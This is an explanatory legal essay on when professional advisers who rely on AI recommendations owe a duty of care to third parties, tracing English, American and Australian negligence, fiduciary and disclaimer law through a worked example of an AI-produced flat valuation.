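# Advisers' duties to third parties when AI systems supply their recommendations

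## Who is the adviser, who is the principal and who is the outsider?

Professional advice is a recommendation that someone with special training gives to another person, who then decides whether to act on it. Surveyors value homes for banks, doctors assess claimants for insurers, auditors report on company accounts, and lawyers and officials tell clients or ministers what they may do. This advice usually affects other people too. A bank's valuation can determine what a family pays for a flat, and a doctor's report can lead an insurer to end a claimant's disability payments. Courts have therefore had to decide when advisers owe a duty of care to people who did not hire them.

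Recommendations increasingly come from decision-support AI, which produces a score, figure or draft for a person to judge before using it. Few disputes about such systems have reached the English courts. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues (July 2026), sets out how existing law would probably apply to them. It is a Legal Statement written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The statement leaves out data protection and the use of AI by public authorities, so it is less useful for official advisers than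 for surveyors or solicitors.

### The three roles

The adviser is the professional who gives the recommendation. The principal is the client, employer or official the adviser works for, who decides what to do with the advice. An outsider, or third party in legal terms, is anyone else the advice affects.

People's roles can change from one piece of advice to the next. When a doctor advises a patient she is treating, the patient is the principal. If an insurer hires the same doctor to assess that patient's claim, the insurer is the principal and the patient is an outsider. A solicitor who acts for both a home buyer and the buyer's lender has two principals.

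An adviser who uses an AI tool relies on a chain of companies. The UKJT borrowed a list of the parties involved from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The list runs from data providers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), application developers and hosting suppliers to users and affected third parties. In professional work, the single category of "users" covers both the adviser who operates the tool and the principal who acts on the result and may not know that a tool was involved.

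Each party in this chain usually has a contract with the next. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, reports that the UKJT expects contracts to settle most questions of liability among the companies in the supply chain. The outsider usually has no contract with the adviser or anyone further up the chain, and so must base any claim on something other than contract.

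The AI system holds none of the three roles. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) explain in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that it has no legal personality and cannot be liable. Any claim over a bad AI recommendation must therefore be brought against a person or a company. An employer cannot be vicariously liable for the system either. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, and Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that it therefore needs a human wrongdoer, such as an employee who used the system carelessly.

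### Three kinds of outsider

Some outsiders read the advice and rely on it to make their own decisions. For example, a home buyer agrees a price based on the lender's valuation, or an investor buys shares based on an audit report. Any loss they suffer is normally only financial. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Judges treat it more warily than physical injury, and most of the leading cases on duty concern such readers.

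Other people are the subject of the advice, such as the patient whose claim the insurer's doctor rejects or the job applicant whose CV a recruiter's software marks down. They may never see the recommendation. Somebody else relies on it to decide against them, so they cannot argue that they would have acted differently had the advice been right. Often they want to see the reasoning and have the decision changed before they think about damages, and a negligence claim is poorly suited to achieving either.

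The remaining outsiders are people harmed by bad advice that they neither read nor appear in. For example, an engineer wrongly passes a balcony as sound and it falls on a pedestrian, or an expert's faulty report persuades a court to approve a company's rescue plan and a creditor who was not in court recovers less. The pedestrian has a much easier claim because the harm is physical. The creditor has lost only money, and there is no obvious limit to how many people might lose money through one bad report. English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people, as A&O Shearman observes when discussing the makers of general-purpose AI models. That reluctance is also an obstacle for anyone whose financial loss is several steps removed from an adviser.

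One person can fall into two of these groups. For example, a hospital patient is the subject of a radiologist's report and also relies on it when deciding whether to have treatment.

### What a negligence claim requires

For someone without a contract, the main route to compensation is the tort of negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. A claim might arise, for example, if a radiologist, helped by an AI tool that flagged nothing, reports a scan as clear when it shows a tumour.

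A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a particular person a particular kind of loss. An adviser can owe it to one reader of a report but not another, or for physical injury but not lost profits. The radiologist's case is easy. The UKJT uses almost the same example, and in its view the radiologist owes the patient a duty with or without the help of an AI system.

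A professional breaches the standard of care by failing to do what a reasonable body of the profession would have done. A competent radiologist can miss a tumour, so the mistake alone does not prove a breach. Breach depends on how the radiologist worked, including how they chose, tested and supervised the tool. The standard also changes over time. Whittaker reports the drafters' view that, as AI tools spread, failing to use one may itself become a breach.

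To decide causation, courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the breach. For example, if a patient's tumour was already untreatable on the day of the scan, a careful reading would not have saved the patient, so a claim for the death fails however careless the reading was. The drafters expect this test to work in many AI cases, but see problems where nobody can reconstruct what the system would have produced if handled properly.

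Finally, the loss must be of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have foreseen. Harm from delayed treatment clearly qualifies, but the loss of a business deal because the patient was too ill to sign it is much more doubtful.

Because a claim needs all four elements, bad practice often creates no liability. An adviser who signs an AI system's output without reading it owes no damages if the output is correct, though a regulator or employer may still demand an explanation. Accountability includes having to give that explanation, whereas liability is only the obligation to compensate for a loss.

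### Care and loyalty

Some advisers owe their principals a second, stricter duty because they are fiduciaries, meaning they have undertaken to act for another person with single-minded loyalty. Trustees and company directors are fiduciaries, and so are solicitors in relation to their clients. In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court restated that fiduciaries may not profit from their position or let their own interests conflict with the principal's unless the principal gives fully informed consent.

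Carelessness does not breach a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. In *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a 1996 Court of Appeal case, a solicitor acting for both sides of a mortgage had unwittingly misled the lender about how the buyers were funding the rest of the price. Lord Justice Millett wrote that breach of fiduciary obligation means disloyalty, and that "mere incompetence is not enough". A careless adviser has to compensate the claimant for proven loss, whereas a disloyal fiduciary has to hand over the profit even if the principal lost nothing. An adviser who passes on an AI tool's wrong answer without checking it has at most been careless. But a fiduciary who chose the tool because its vendor paid a secret commission may have breached the duty of loyalty, even if every answer is right.

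Outsiders can seldom claim an adviser's loyalty, because a fiduciary acts, in the Supreme Court's words, "for and only for another". An insurer's doctor cannot be single-mindedly loyal to both the insurer and the patient whose claim the insurer disputes. A trustee can be loyal to several beneficiaries by treating them impartially, but all of them are principals. An adviser can more easily owe a duty of care to both a principal and an outsider. A competent valuation serves both lender and buyer, without the surveyor having to put either one's interests first.

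In *Hopcraft*, customers bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged, and the lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. The court rejected the customers' argument that the dealers owed them loyalty. It held that a customer's dependence on the dealer and confidence in its recommendation did not amount to an undertaking by the dealer to put its own interests aside. Statute can still protect customers who are owed no loyalty. One of them, Mr Johnson, recovered the commission on his loan under consumer credit legislation because his relationship with the lender was unfair. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), that commission came to 25% of the sum lent and 55% of the total charge for credit.

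### What an AI recommendation changes

Almost none of this law depends on the adviser's tools. The practical setting in which a mistake happens, and comes to light, does change.

An outsider who doubts a human surveyor's figure can ask which sales the surveyor compared and why they adjusted the price. A surveyor who used an AI tool may have only the figure, or the figure and a generated explanation that does not necessarily describe how the tool reached it. The UKJT defines AI by its autonomy, which it connects with three difficulties: the link between input and output is hard to predict, the reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited control. Mandagere separates two resulting gaps in proof. One arises because somebody lost, altered or never collected the evidence, and better record-keeping can close it. The other comes from the system's opacity and remains even when the records are good,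 although experts may learn something by rerunning the system with different inputs.

A fault in a valuation tool also affects more people than one surveyor's bad habit, because it reaches the clients of every firm that licenses the tool. Buying from a different supplier helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

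The team then simulated hiring, with up to 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement between models is appropriate, because a weak CV should be rejected everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer second chances than you would expect with 20 separate firms.

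In forecasting, too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across 568 questions, though the models had probably seen the answers to some questions in training. Using more copies of a single model also adds little. *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.679 for copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth roughly 1.4 independent forecasters.

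None of these experiments tested valuations or medical reports, and the size of the effect in those areas is unknown. Sameness is not always bad for the people a system judges. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), which reviews the theory, cites work by Peng and Garg in which a shared algorithm helps applicants find viable matches but makes outcomes more erratic for those at high risk.

A language model's errors can also be hard to spot, because it writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, and an invented precedent has the same layout as a real one. Hughes-Williams and Brain describe the drafters' example of a barrister who files AI-written submissions without removing the fictitious cases. The barrister has breached the duty of care and may be in contempt of court. In imaging, the problem is subtler because a tool may make errors that human radiologists find hard to see.

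The adviser may also have skipped the work that used to expose mistakes. A surveyor who prepares a valuation by hand looks up recent sales and may notice that the flat downstairs sold for much less. When an AI system supplies the figure, checking it becomes a separate task that someone has to decide to do, and people tend to accept automated output too readily (automation bias). Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes a High Court case, *Cork v Smith*, in which lawyers relied on an insolvency rule that an AI system had made up. The tool had carried warnings, but nobody properly verified the output. The lawyers then used AI again to try to justify the error, and their supervising solicitors did not know that anyone had used it.

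### The valuation of a flat

A lender considering a mortgage on a flat asks a surveyor to value the flat. The surveyor uses a software company's AI valuation tool, which returns a figure of £300,000. The surveyor signs a report giving that figure and sends it to the lender. The lender makes the loan, and the buyer, who is not the surveyor's client, pays £300,000 for a flat worth £250,000.

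## When does an adviser owe a duty to someone who is not the client?

The buyer of the £300,000 flat has no contract with the surveyor, so a claim for the missing £50,000 depends on whether the surveyor owed the buyer a duty of care. Courts have been wary of such duties for almost a century, mainly because one carelessly written document can reach many readers.

### Ultramares and the fear of unlimited claims

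In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (New York Court of Appeals, 1931), an accounting firm had audited a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the importer was insolvent. One of its employees had entered $706,843 of invented sales in the books. The junior accountant who came across the entry added it to the total, assuming it was correct and thinking it might be verified later.

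The accountants gave Stern 32 certified copies of the balance sheet. They knew Stern would show the copies to lenders and trading partners, but not which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, asked for a certified balance sheet before lending, received one of the copies, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

Chief Judge Cardozo agreed that the evidence showed a careless audit, but rejected the negligence claim. He reasoned that if accountants owed a duty to every lender who might see their certificate, one slip could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v Shepard*, he had let a buyer of beans recover from a weigher hired by the seller. The weigher knew that the buyer would rely on the certificate to pay for a specific load, so the possible loss was small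 and known in advance.

Ultramares did win a new trial on its fraud claim. The certificate stated as fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's accounts, and someone who vouches for a fact without any knowledge of it may be dishonest as well as careless. English law has a similar rule. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UKJT considers that a person can be liable in deceit for an AI-generated statement if they were reckless about whether it was true. A surveyor who writes "I have checked this figure" under an AI valuation without checking it therefore risks a claim in deceit as well as negligence.

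### Assumption of responsibility

Modern English law on this question begins with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to book advertising for a client at its own risk. Through its bank, it asked the client's bank, Heller, whether the client was creditworthy. Heller gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care to someone with whom they have no contract, even if the loss is purely financial. Heller was not liable because of its disclaimer.

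The duty rests on an assumption of responsibility, meaning conduct from which a court concludes that the adviser accepted responsibility to someone for the accuracy of a statement. Lord Reid explained the idea in a passage reproduced in Estates Gazette's report of a later case, *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)*. A person who knows that someone is relying on their skill can decline to answer, or can answer with a warning that they take no responsibility or have not made the inquiries a careful answer needs. If they answer without a warning, they accept some responsibility for taking care.

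In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the surveyors were advising a building society that was lending to Mrs Smith. She was buying a modest house in Norwich and paid the society £36.89 towards a valuation. The surveyor saw that someone had removed the chimney breasts on the first floor, but did not check what was holding up the chimneys above. His report said that the house needed no essential repairs. Mrs Smith bought it for £18,000, and 18 months later a chimney flue fell through her bedroom ceiling.

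The House of Lords held the surveyors liable to the buyer. Lord Griffiths thought a "voluntary" assumption of responsibility was an unrealistic test, because few professionals, if asked, would say they accepted responsibility to anyone but their client. He asked instead whether the reader's loss was foreseeable, whether the relationship was close enough (proximity), and whether a duty would be just and reasonable. The surveyors knew that about 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation, and they had the work only because the buyer paid a fee. The duty extended only to this buyer, not to later owners, and the sum at stake could not exceed the value of a modest house.

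The Lords decided a second appeal at the same time. Mr and Mrs Harris had borrowed from a council that never showed them its valuation. They assumed from the loan offer that the surveyor had found nothing seriously wrong, and recovered £12,000. So a buyer can rely on a valuation without having read it, and presumably without knowing that an AI tool produced the figure.

A year later, *Caparo Industries v Dickman* showed how much the purpose of the advice matters. Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that it had really made a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty even if the audit was careless. A company audit exists so that the shareholders as a body can hold the directors to account, but Caparo had used it to pick an investment. Lord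 Bridge said that, for a duty to arise, the adviser must know that the statement will reach the claimant, or an identifiable class that includes the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the claimant is very likely to rely on it.

The reliance must also be reasonable. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a borrower's solicitor wrongly told the lender that her client was paying off the whole loan, and the lender released its security without checking its own file. The UK Supreme Court found no duty, because a solicitor would not expect a bank to take the other side's word for something it could easily check. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire*, decided the same year, the court warned against treating foreseeability, proximity and fairness as a formula to apply afresh to every claim. Judges start from decided cases and reason by analogy, so an adviser's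 use of an AI tool is unlikely to change who is owed a duty.

### The American test

American law varies by state, but many courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Under section 552, a professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable to a limited group of people, those the professional means to guide or knows the client means to pass the information to. The professional does not need to know their names. Their loss must come from the transaction that the professional or client had in mind, or one much like it.

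In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court adopted this test instead of the wider one used at trial. Arthur Young had audited Osborne Computer and given the company 100 printed copies of a clean audit opinion. The accounts showed a profit of $69,000, but an expert for the investors who sued put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million. Osborne collapsed within months. The trial judge told the jury that an accountant owes a duty to anyone who reasonably and foreseeably relies on audited accounts, and the jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million.

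The Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that foreseeable reliance was not enough. Since the jury had also cleared Arthur Young of negligent misrepresentation, the claim that section 552 does allow, the investors recovered nothing from the firm. The court reasoned, among other things, that the client, not the auditor, has primary control over the accounts, and that investors can make their own inquiries or negotiate for protection. Few American courts have adopted a foreseeability test for accountants. A later judgment reproduced in Harvard's *Economic Harm* counted only two jurisdictions that had.

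### Outsiders who did not rely on the advice

Unlike all these claimants, the two daughters in *White v Jones* (1995) had not acted on what an adviser said. Their father had cut them out of his will, but he made peace with them and told his solicitors to prepare a new one leaving them £9,000 each. The solicitors delayed, and he died before they had done it. His estate had a claim against the solicitors but had lost nothing, while the daughters had lost their legacies but had no contract. By three votes to two, the House of Lords let the daughters sue, because otherwise no one could have recovered the lost money. The daughters' interests also matched the client's, since he wanted them to have the money.

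Courts have reached different results on whether the writer of a report owes a duty to the person it is about. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer owed a former employee a duty of care when writing a reference. But in *Kapfunde v Abbey National* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a doctor who assessed a job applicant's medical questionnaire for an employer owed the applicant no duty to protect her from losing the job. A patient whose claim is rejected by an insurer's doctor is in a position closer to the applicant's than to the former employee's. If the doctor relied on an AI score, data-protection and anti-discrimination law may give the patient better rights than negligence law does.

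### What the flat's buyer could recover

*Smith* comes close to establishing that the surveyor owes a duty to a buyer who plans to live in the flat. The surveyor knows that a buyer exists, that this buyer will probably rely on the valuation, and roughly how much is at stake. None of that depends on how the surveyor reached the figure. A buyer who plans to let the flat would have a weaker claim, because in *Scullion v Bank of Scotland* (2011) the Court of Appeal refused to extend *Smith* to such a buyer, whom a surveyor would expect to behave like a business and take separate advice.

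Even where there is a duty, the buyer cannot recover every loss from the purchase. The buyer paid £300,000 for a flat worth £250,000 and can claim the £50,000 difference. If prices then fall by a fifth, the flat is worth £200,000 and the buyer has lost £100,000, but the surveyor is not liable for the £50,000 caused by the fall. In the 1996 case usually called *SAAMCO*, the House of Lords held that damages for a careless valuation exclude losses from a general fall in the market, according to *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK Llp*, a case note on swarb.co.uk.

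*SAAMCO* also limits the surveyor's liability to the lender. Suppose the lender advanced £270,000, the buyer defaulted, and the flat sold for £200,000. The lender has lost £70,000, and might not have made the loan at all if it had known the flat's true value. Its damages are still capped at £50,000, the amount by which the surveyor overvalued the flat.

The reason is the purpose of the advice. In the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), auditors had wrongly told a small lender that it could use "hedge accounting", a method that kept swings in the value of its interest-rate swaps out of its accounts. The lender built a mortgage business around those swaps. When the auditors discovered their mistake, the lender turned out to have too little capital to satisfy its regulator and paid more than £32 million to exit the swaps.

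The lower courts had refused to award that cost. The Supreme Court allowed it because the lender had sought the advice to learn whether the business model would work within the capital rules. The court asked what risk the duty was meant to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk. It then halved the damages because the lender had been overambitious in matching swaps to mortgages. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, in *The evolving standard*, expect the same test of risk to limit liability when professionals use AI. A surveyor who values a flat for a mortgage is therefore unlikely to be liable for the profits the buyer hoped to make by running a business from it.

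### The rating agency that believed the bank

The closest precedent for unchecked AI output is probably an Australian case that did not involve AI. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro created a product that was in effect a leveraged bet on the cost of insuring companies' debts. When the bet lost money, the stake increased, up to 15 times the capital invested. The bank hired the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the product.

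The rating depended heavily on how much the underlying market index moved. According to GlobalCapital's *Using S&P as a punchbag distracts from bigger questions*, the bank told S&P five times that the index's average volatility was 15%, when the true figure was nearly double that. Banking Day's *Judge blasts Standard & Poor's* quotes the trial judge's finding that S&P believed the bank and did not calculate the figure itself, "although it could easily have done so". S&P gave the product AAA, its highest rating. The judge found that no rational agency could have given it that rating using the right figure.

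Twelve councils in New South Wales bought the product through an intermediary. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) recounts that they invested A$17 million, lost more than 90% of it within two years, and would not have bought the product without the AAA rating. They sued S&P, the bank and the intermediary, and won at trial in 2012.

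The appeal court upheld the result in *ABN AMRO v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014). S&P did not know the councils' names, but it knew that investors in this product would rely on the rating and would probably lose their money if S&P was careless. The class of investors and the kind of loss were therefore known, so the objection in *Ultramares* did not apply. The councils had no other information about the product's creditworthiness and could not have repeated S&P's analysis. The court limited S&P's duty to taking care over its opinion on credit risk. The court also divided the loss equally among the three defendants, rejected the argument that the councils had been careless themselves, and upheld findings that S&P had broken Australian statutes against misleading conduct. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) says the trial decision is believed to be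 the first judgment against a rating agency for negligence or misleading conduct.

S&P's defenders had argued that investors should not buy what they do not understand, and that a duty would turn the agency into an insurer. Varma's *On rating Rembrandts* quotes the trial judge's replies. The judge said to the first argument that prudent people know the limits of their own knowledge and look for someone they can trust to assess the rest. She said to the second that the duty concerned how carefully S&P had worked when it gave the rating, whatever happened to the product later.

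Varma, writing from a financial modelling perspective rather than a legal one, thinks the product should not have been rated, because its main risk was market price movements and a failure cost investors 90% of their money, far more than the typical loss on a top-rated company bond. If he is right, correcting the volatility figure would have fixed the calculation but left S&P using the wrong kind of model. An adviser can make the same mistake with an AI tool by checking every input but never asking whether the tool suits the job.

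### How far the analogy holds

Like S&P, the surveyor in the flat example accepted a crucial figure from someone else and issued it with a professional's authority to people who could not test it. *Bathurst* is good support for the view that a professional cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the figure came from someone else.

The analogy is weaker on fault. S&P could have worked out the volatility from market data, but a surveyor usually cannot reconstruct how an AI system reached £300,000, though they can easily compare the result with recent sales. Where no useful check exists, a claimant would have to argue that a competent professional would not have used the tool at all. S&P also had an obvious reason for suspicion, because the bank wanted a high rating. A software company seldom cares what one flat is worth, so a surveyor would need some other reason for suspicion, such as known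 errors in the tool or an odd result.

The bank, which had known that its claims were wrong, was also a defendant, and a court could make it pay. An AI system cannot pay any of the outsider's loss, so unless the developer is also liable, the adviser may be the only person the outsider can realistically sue.

English courts might not follow *Bathurst*. After the trial, CMS's *Australian Court orders rating agency to pay damages for misleading investors* noted that English courts had shown little sympathy for claims by sophisticated investors. After the appeal, CMS's *Financial lines* said that a duty would be much harder to establish if the investors could assess the risk themselves or pay someone to do it. Home buyers are in a better position than investors because *Smith* already protects them.

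### Can a disclaimer about AI bind an outsider?

Suppose the surveyor writes in the report, "We used an AI valuation tool and accept no responsibility to the buyer." That notice would probably prevent a duty from arising under the reasoning in *Hedley Byrne*. But Parliament has since restricted such notices. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and allows them to exclude liability for other losses only where that is reasonable. For notices aimed at consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has replaced the reasonableness test with a test of fairness.

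In *Smith*, the disclaimer was clear and printed in red, but the Lords refused to enforce it. The surveyors' side argued that a disclaimer stops the duty from arising, leaving no liability for the Act to regulate. The Lords answered that a court must first ask whether there would be a duty without the notice, and then whether it is reasonable to let the surveyor rely on the notice. Lord Griffiths listed four matters that a judge should always consider: the parties' bargaining power, whether the reader could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear or insure the loss.

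Most of these factors count against the surveyor of the flat. The buyer cannot negotiate with the lender's surveyor. Valuing an ordinary flat is routine work, and it does not become difficult because the surveyor chose to use an opaque tool. Surveyors carry insurance and most buyers do not. A second valuation is expensive, and it may add little if the second surveyor licenses the same software or a competitor's tool with similar errors.

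Whether an adviser owes a duty to someone who is not the client can depend on who reads the advice. In *Stevenson v Nationwide Building Society* (1984), the judge upheld a disclaimer because the buyer was an estate agent who understood such reports. Lord Griffiths left open the position for industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses.

Telling readers about AI use is different from disclaiming responsibility. A lender might pass on a figure marked "automated estimate, not checked by a surveyor". Slaughter and May report the UKJT's view that someone who passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. The label also gives readers less reason to rely on the figure. But a surveyor who signs a valuation is giving a professional opinion, and a footnote about software does not change that. Notices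 are even less useful against people who never see the report and have agreed to nothing, such as a pedestrian under a balcony that the report covers.

### Duties that can override loyalty to the client

So far, the surveyor could satisfy both the lender and the buyer with the same competent report. Cases are harder when protecting an outsider means acting against the client's wishes.

The best-known case is *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable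 care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim or the police, even though the patient spoke in confidence. California's legislature later limited the rule to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

English courts have been more cautious. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), doctors knew that a man had Huntington's disease, which each of his children had an even chance of inheriting. He refused to let them tell his pregnant daughter. The High Court held that the doctors owed the daughter a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but had not breached it.

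A lawyer's overriding duty is to the court, which the lawyer must not mislead, whatever the client wants. A solicitor who discovers that an AI system invented a case in a filed document has to correct the record, and must stop acting for a client who refuses to allow this. In *Ayinde* (2025), an English case about false citations, lawyers had to pay some of the other side's wasted costs. The other side normally gets no damages, because a lawyer seldom owes it a duty of care.

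Engineers' codes of ethics put public safety first. The American National Society of Professional Engineers tells members to notify the client and any other appropriate authority if the client overrules their judgement and life or property is in danger. Members who breach the code can be disciplined even if nobody has yet been harmed. Auditors' reporting duties are statutory. Under US securities law, an auditor who becomes aware of information indicating a possible illegal act must investigate, and must raise it within the company unless it is clearly inconsequential. If the directors do not deal with a serious case, it can be reported to the regulator. The *Bily* court quoted an earlier description of the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and investors, but still refused to let most of them sue for negligence.

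### Does an AI risk flag count as knowledge?

Many of these duties start when the adviser knows or suspects something. An AI system that screens therapy notes, structural surveys or company ledgers may raise a warning before any person has noticed a problem. That warning is not a human belief, and the system is not an employee whose knowledge could be treated as the adviser's. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind to decide what a party using trading software had known. That software followed fixed rules, so the case offers limited help with a system whose outputs nobody can predict.

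Whether an AI warning triggers a duty depends largely on how the duty is worded. Under the narrowed Californian rule, a therapist's duty arises only if a patient makes an actual threat, so a risk score alone does not trigger it. English money-laundering law is much stricter. Accountants and others in regulated businesses commit an offence if they fail to report when they know or suspect laundering, or have reasonable grounds to suspect it. An accountant who left a credible AI warning unopened would struggle to argue that there were no reasonable grounds for suspicion.

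Treating every flag as knowledge that a patient is dangerous would be a mistake, because most flags may be false. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 patients will become violent, and that a tool flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would produce 80 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged patients would be dangerous. Therapists who warned someone about every flagged patient would break confidentiality almost 5,000 times for no benefit.

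A better rule is that a flag obliges the adviser to investigate. This matches the approach to valuations that Lord Templeman endorsed in *Smith*, under which a surveyor need not lift every carpet but must take reasonable steps to follow up a specific ground for suspicion. Whether the adviser then has a duty to warn or report depends on what the investigation finds. In *Bily*, a senior auditor had identified $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended writing to the board about weak controls. The firm did not send the letter, and issued its clean opinion a month later. If software had raised the same concern, the partners would have had just as much reason to investigate.

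### Should the duties be wider?

The main argument for wider duties is that outsiders cannot protect themselves. The flat's buyer does not choose the valuation tool, see its error rate or know which sales it used. The lender could ask about these things but has less reason to because, as Lord Templeman observed, a buyer whose house turns out to be worthless still owes the lender the whole loan. The surveyor is best placed to test the tool, and a duty to the buyer gives the surveyor another reason to do so. Alexi's *What is the effect of a liability-imposing rule of liability for auditors* reproduces a similar argument from *Bily*, that liability to foreseeable readers may lead accountants to review more thoroughly and supervise more closely. A wider duty also spreads losses, since a small rise in every client's fee can pay for a loss that would ruin one outsider.

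However, advisers who fear claims may become defensive. The surveyors' counsel in *Smith* predicted slower, gloomier reports and higher fees. The building society had begun to offer buyers a choice between a valuation without liability and a report that involved no extra work but came with a duty of care. The report cost £100 more for a £20,000 house and £200 more for a £200,000 one, and few buyers chose it. Lord Griffiths doubted that insurance premiums would rise by nearly that much. Wider liability might also lead an adviser to reject an AI tool that is more accurate than the alternatives, which would leave outsiders worse off.

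Insurance is the more serious difficulty. Insurers can cover surveyors' mistakes cheaply because most of the mistakes are unrelated to one another. If hundreds of firms use the same valuation tool, a single fault can produce thousands of claims in the same year. This could already happen under *Smith*, and a duty to every foreseeable reader would greatly increase the number of claims.

The present boundary seems about right for people who read advice. It protects an ordinary home buyer when the surveyor knows the buyer is relying on the valuation, and an adviser's use of an AI tool is not a good reason to extend that protection to every later reader. People who are the subject of a report, like the applicant in *Kapfunde*, have the weakest protection. They are few and easy to identify, so a duty to them would not create the unlimited liability that Cardozo feared. The duty could set the doctor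 against the employer or insurer who asked for the report, which is the stronger objection, but a doctor can read a questionnaire carefully without owing the applicant any loyalty.

Lord Griffiths suggested that, for very large risks, an adviser might reasonably limit liability to the amount of their insurance cover. Such a limit could protect a firm from ruin after a widespread software fault. But the cover would need to be large enough to meet all the claims from one fault, or buyers with modest losses would not be fully compensated.

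## How much checking does reasonable care require?

Even if the surveyor owes the flat's buyer a duty of care, a wrong valuation is a breach only if the surveyor took less care than a competent surveyor would have. The buyer's claim therefore depends on which checks a competent surveyor would make before signing a valuation produced by an AI tool.

### The professional standard

English courts take the basic test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A hospital gave Mr Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent just because others would act differently. The jury found for the hospital. Courts now apply the test to other professions.

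Under *Bolam* alone, professionals could defend a careless practice by showing that their peers followed it too, as surveyors might if most of them signed AI valuations unread. The House of Lords limited this defence in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), holding that a practice must withstand logical analysis. A judge can therefore reject expert evidence supporting a practice if the experts have not sensibly weighed its risks against its benefits. The Lords expected judges to do this rarely, and in *Bolitho* itself they accepted the defence experts' view.

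A common practice can still be indefensible, as in an earlier Hong Kong case, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984). A lender's solicitors handed over its money in return for a promise from the other side's solicitor to send the property documents later, and that solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held the lender's solicitors negligent, even though almost all solicitors in Hong Kong worked this way, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

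Signing AI valuations without reading them would probably fail the same test. Suppose a tool makes a serious error on one flat in 200, costing someone £50,000 each time, for an average loss of £250 per flat. If comparing the figure with recent local sales takes £30 of a surveyor's time and catches half the errors, it prevents an average of £125 of loss per flat. A court would expect the profession to have a reason for skipping such a cheap check, although it would not do the calculation in this form.

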